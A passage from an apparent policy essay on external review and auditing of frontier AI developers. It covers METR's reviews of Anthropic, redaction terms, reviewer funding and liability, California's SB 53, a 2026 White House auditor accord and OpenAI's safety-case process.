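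The objection that outside reviewers lack authority is hard to answer, because a bank can't send its examiners away, while Anthropic has only promised not to send its reviewers away. But a reviewer who can't stop a release can still tell the public that the argument for it is weak, as METR did in October.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra considers auditing valuable but fears that talk of it is getting ahead of the science, and wants companies to publish their evidence so that others can develop standards.

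Inside access doesn't solve that problem, and it can make a review harder for outsiders to check. The October review drew on one document, and Anthropic redacted nothing from the review. METR saw far more for its November assessment of Anthropic's AI research, but Anthropic redacted much of that assessment.

### Who publishes, who pays and who is liable

Under the terms Сизов reports, Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's November assessment describes a wider right to redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

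With a disclosure like that, readers can tell how far they are relying on the reviewer's word. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It similarly states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Payment puts less visible pressure on a reviewer than a veto does. A firm that depends on one developer for its income may soften a finding to keep the contract, even if the developer never asks it to. Anthropic says that evaluators must be financially and operationally independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR relies on the company for access, which the company could withdraw. Public funding or an industry-wide levy would make a reviewer's income depend less on its verdict,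 though someone would then have to decide which reviewers to fund.

Liability is the least developed part of the system. In the United States, investors can sue an accounting firm over false statements in accounts it certified for a share offering, and the firm can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably. AI evaluators have no comparable standard, partly because of the problem Cotra describes. If nobody agrees on how to test for misalignment, a court can't easily judge whether an evaluator tested carefully enough. Strict liability might backfire, since evaluators could protect themselves by certifying only trivial facts, such as the date of a test.

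Courts could more easily hold evaluators to the narrower duties of disclosing conflicts of interest, not misreporting results and accurately describing what they examined. The lender can put these duties in its reviewer's contract. It should also have its board, rather than the development team, choose the reviewer. The lender should fix the fee before the work starts and require that the board receive the full text of the review.

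### Where requirements stand

California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and lets government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a critical first step and reports that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. It also says California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, but they must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

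A reviewer should also check which document the law requires a developer to follow. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic supplemented its Responsible Scaling Policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends this as necessary for flexibility.

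The White House accord of September 2026 goes further on auditors but is voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date they are to announce a timetable for technical controls, which must meet minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

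Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who sees only selected documents.

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. The dissent report in its guidelines for training runs answers part of Leveson's objection, because one person's job is to find out why the case might be wrong. But the dissenter still works for OpenAI, and outsiders can judge the dissent only if OpenAI publishes it or shows it to an auditor who may publish it.
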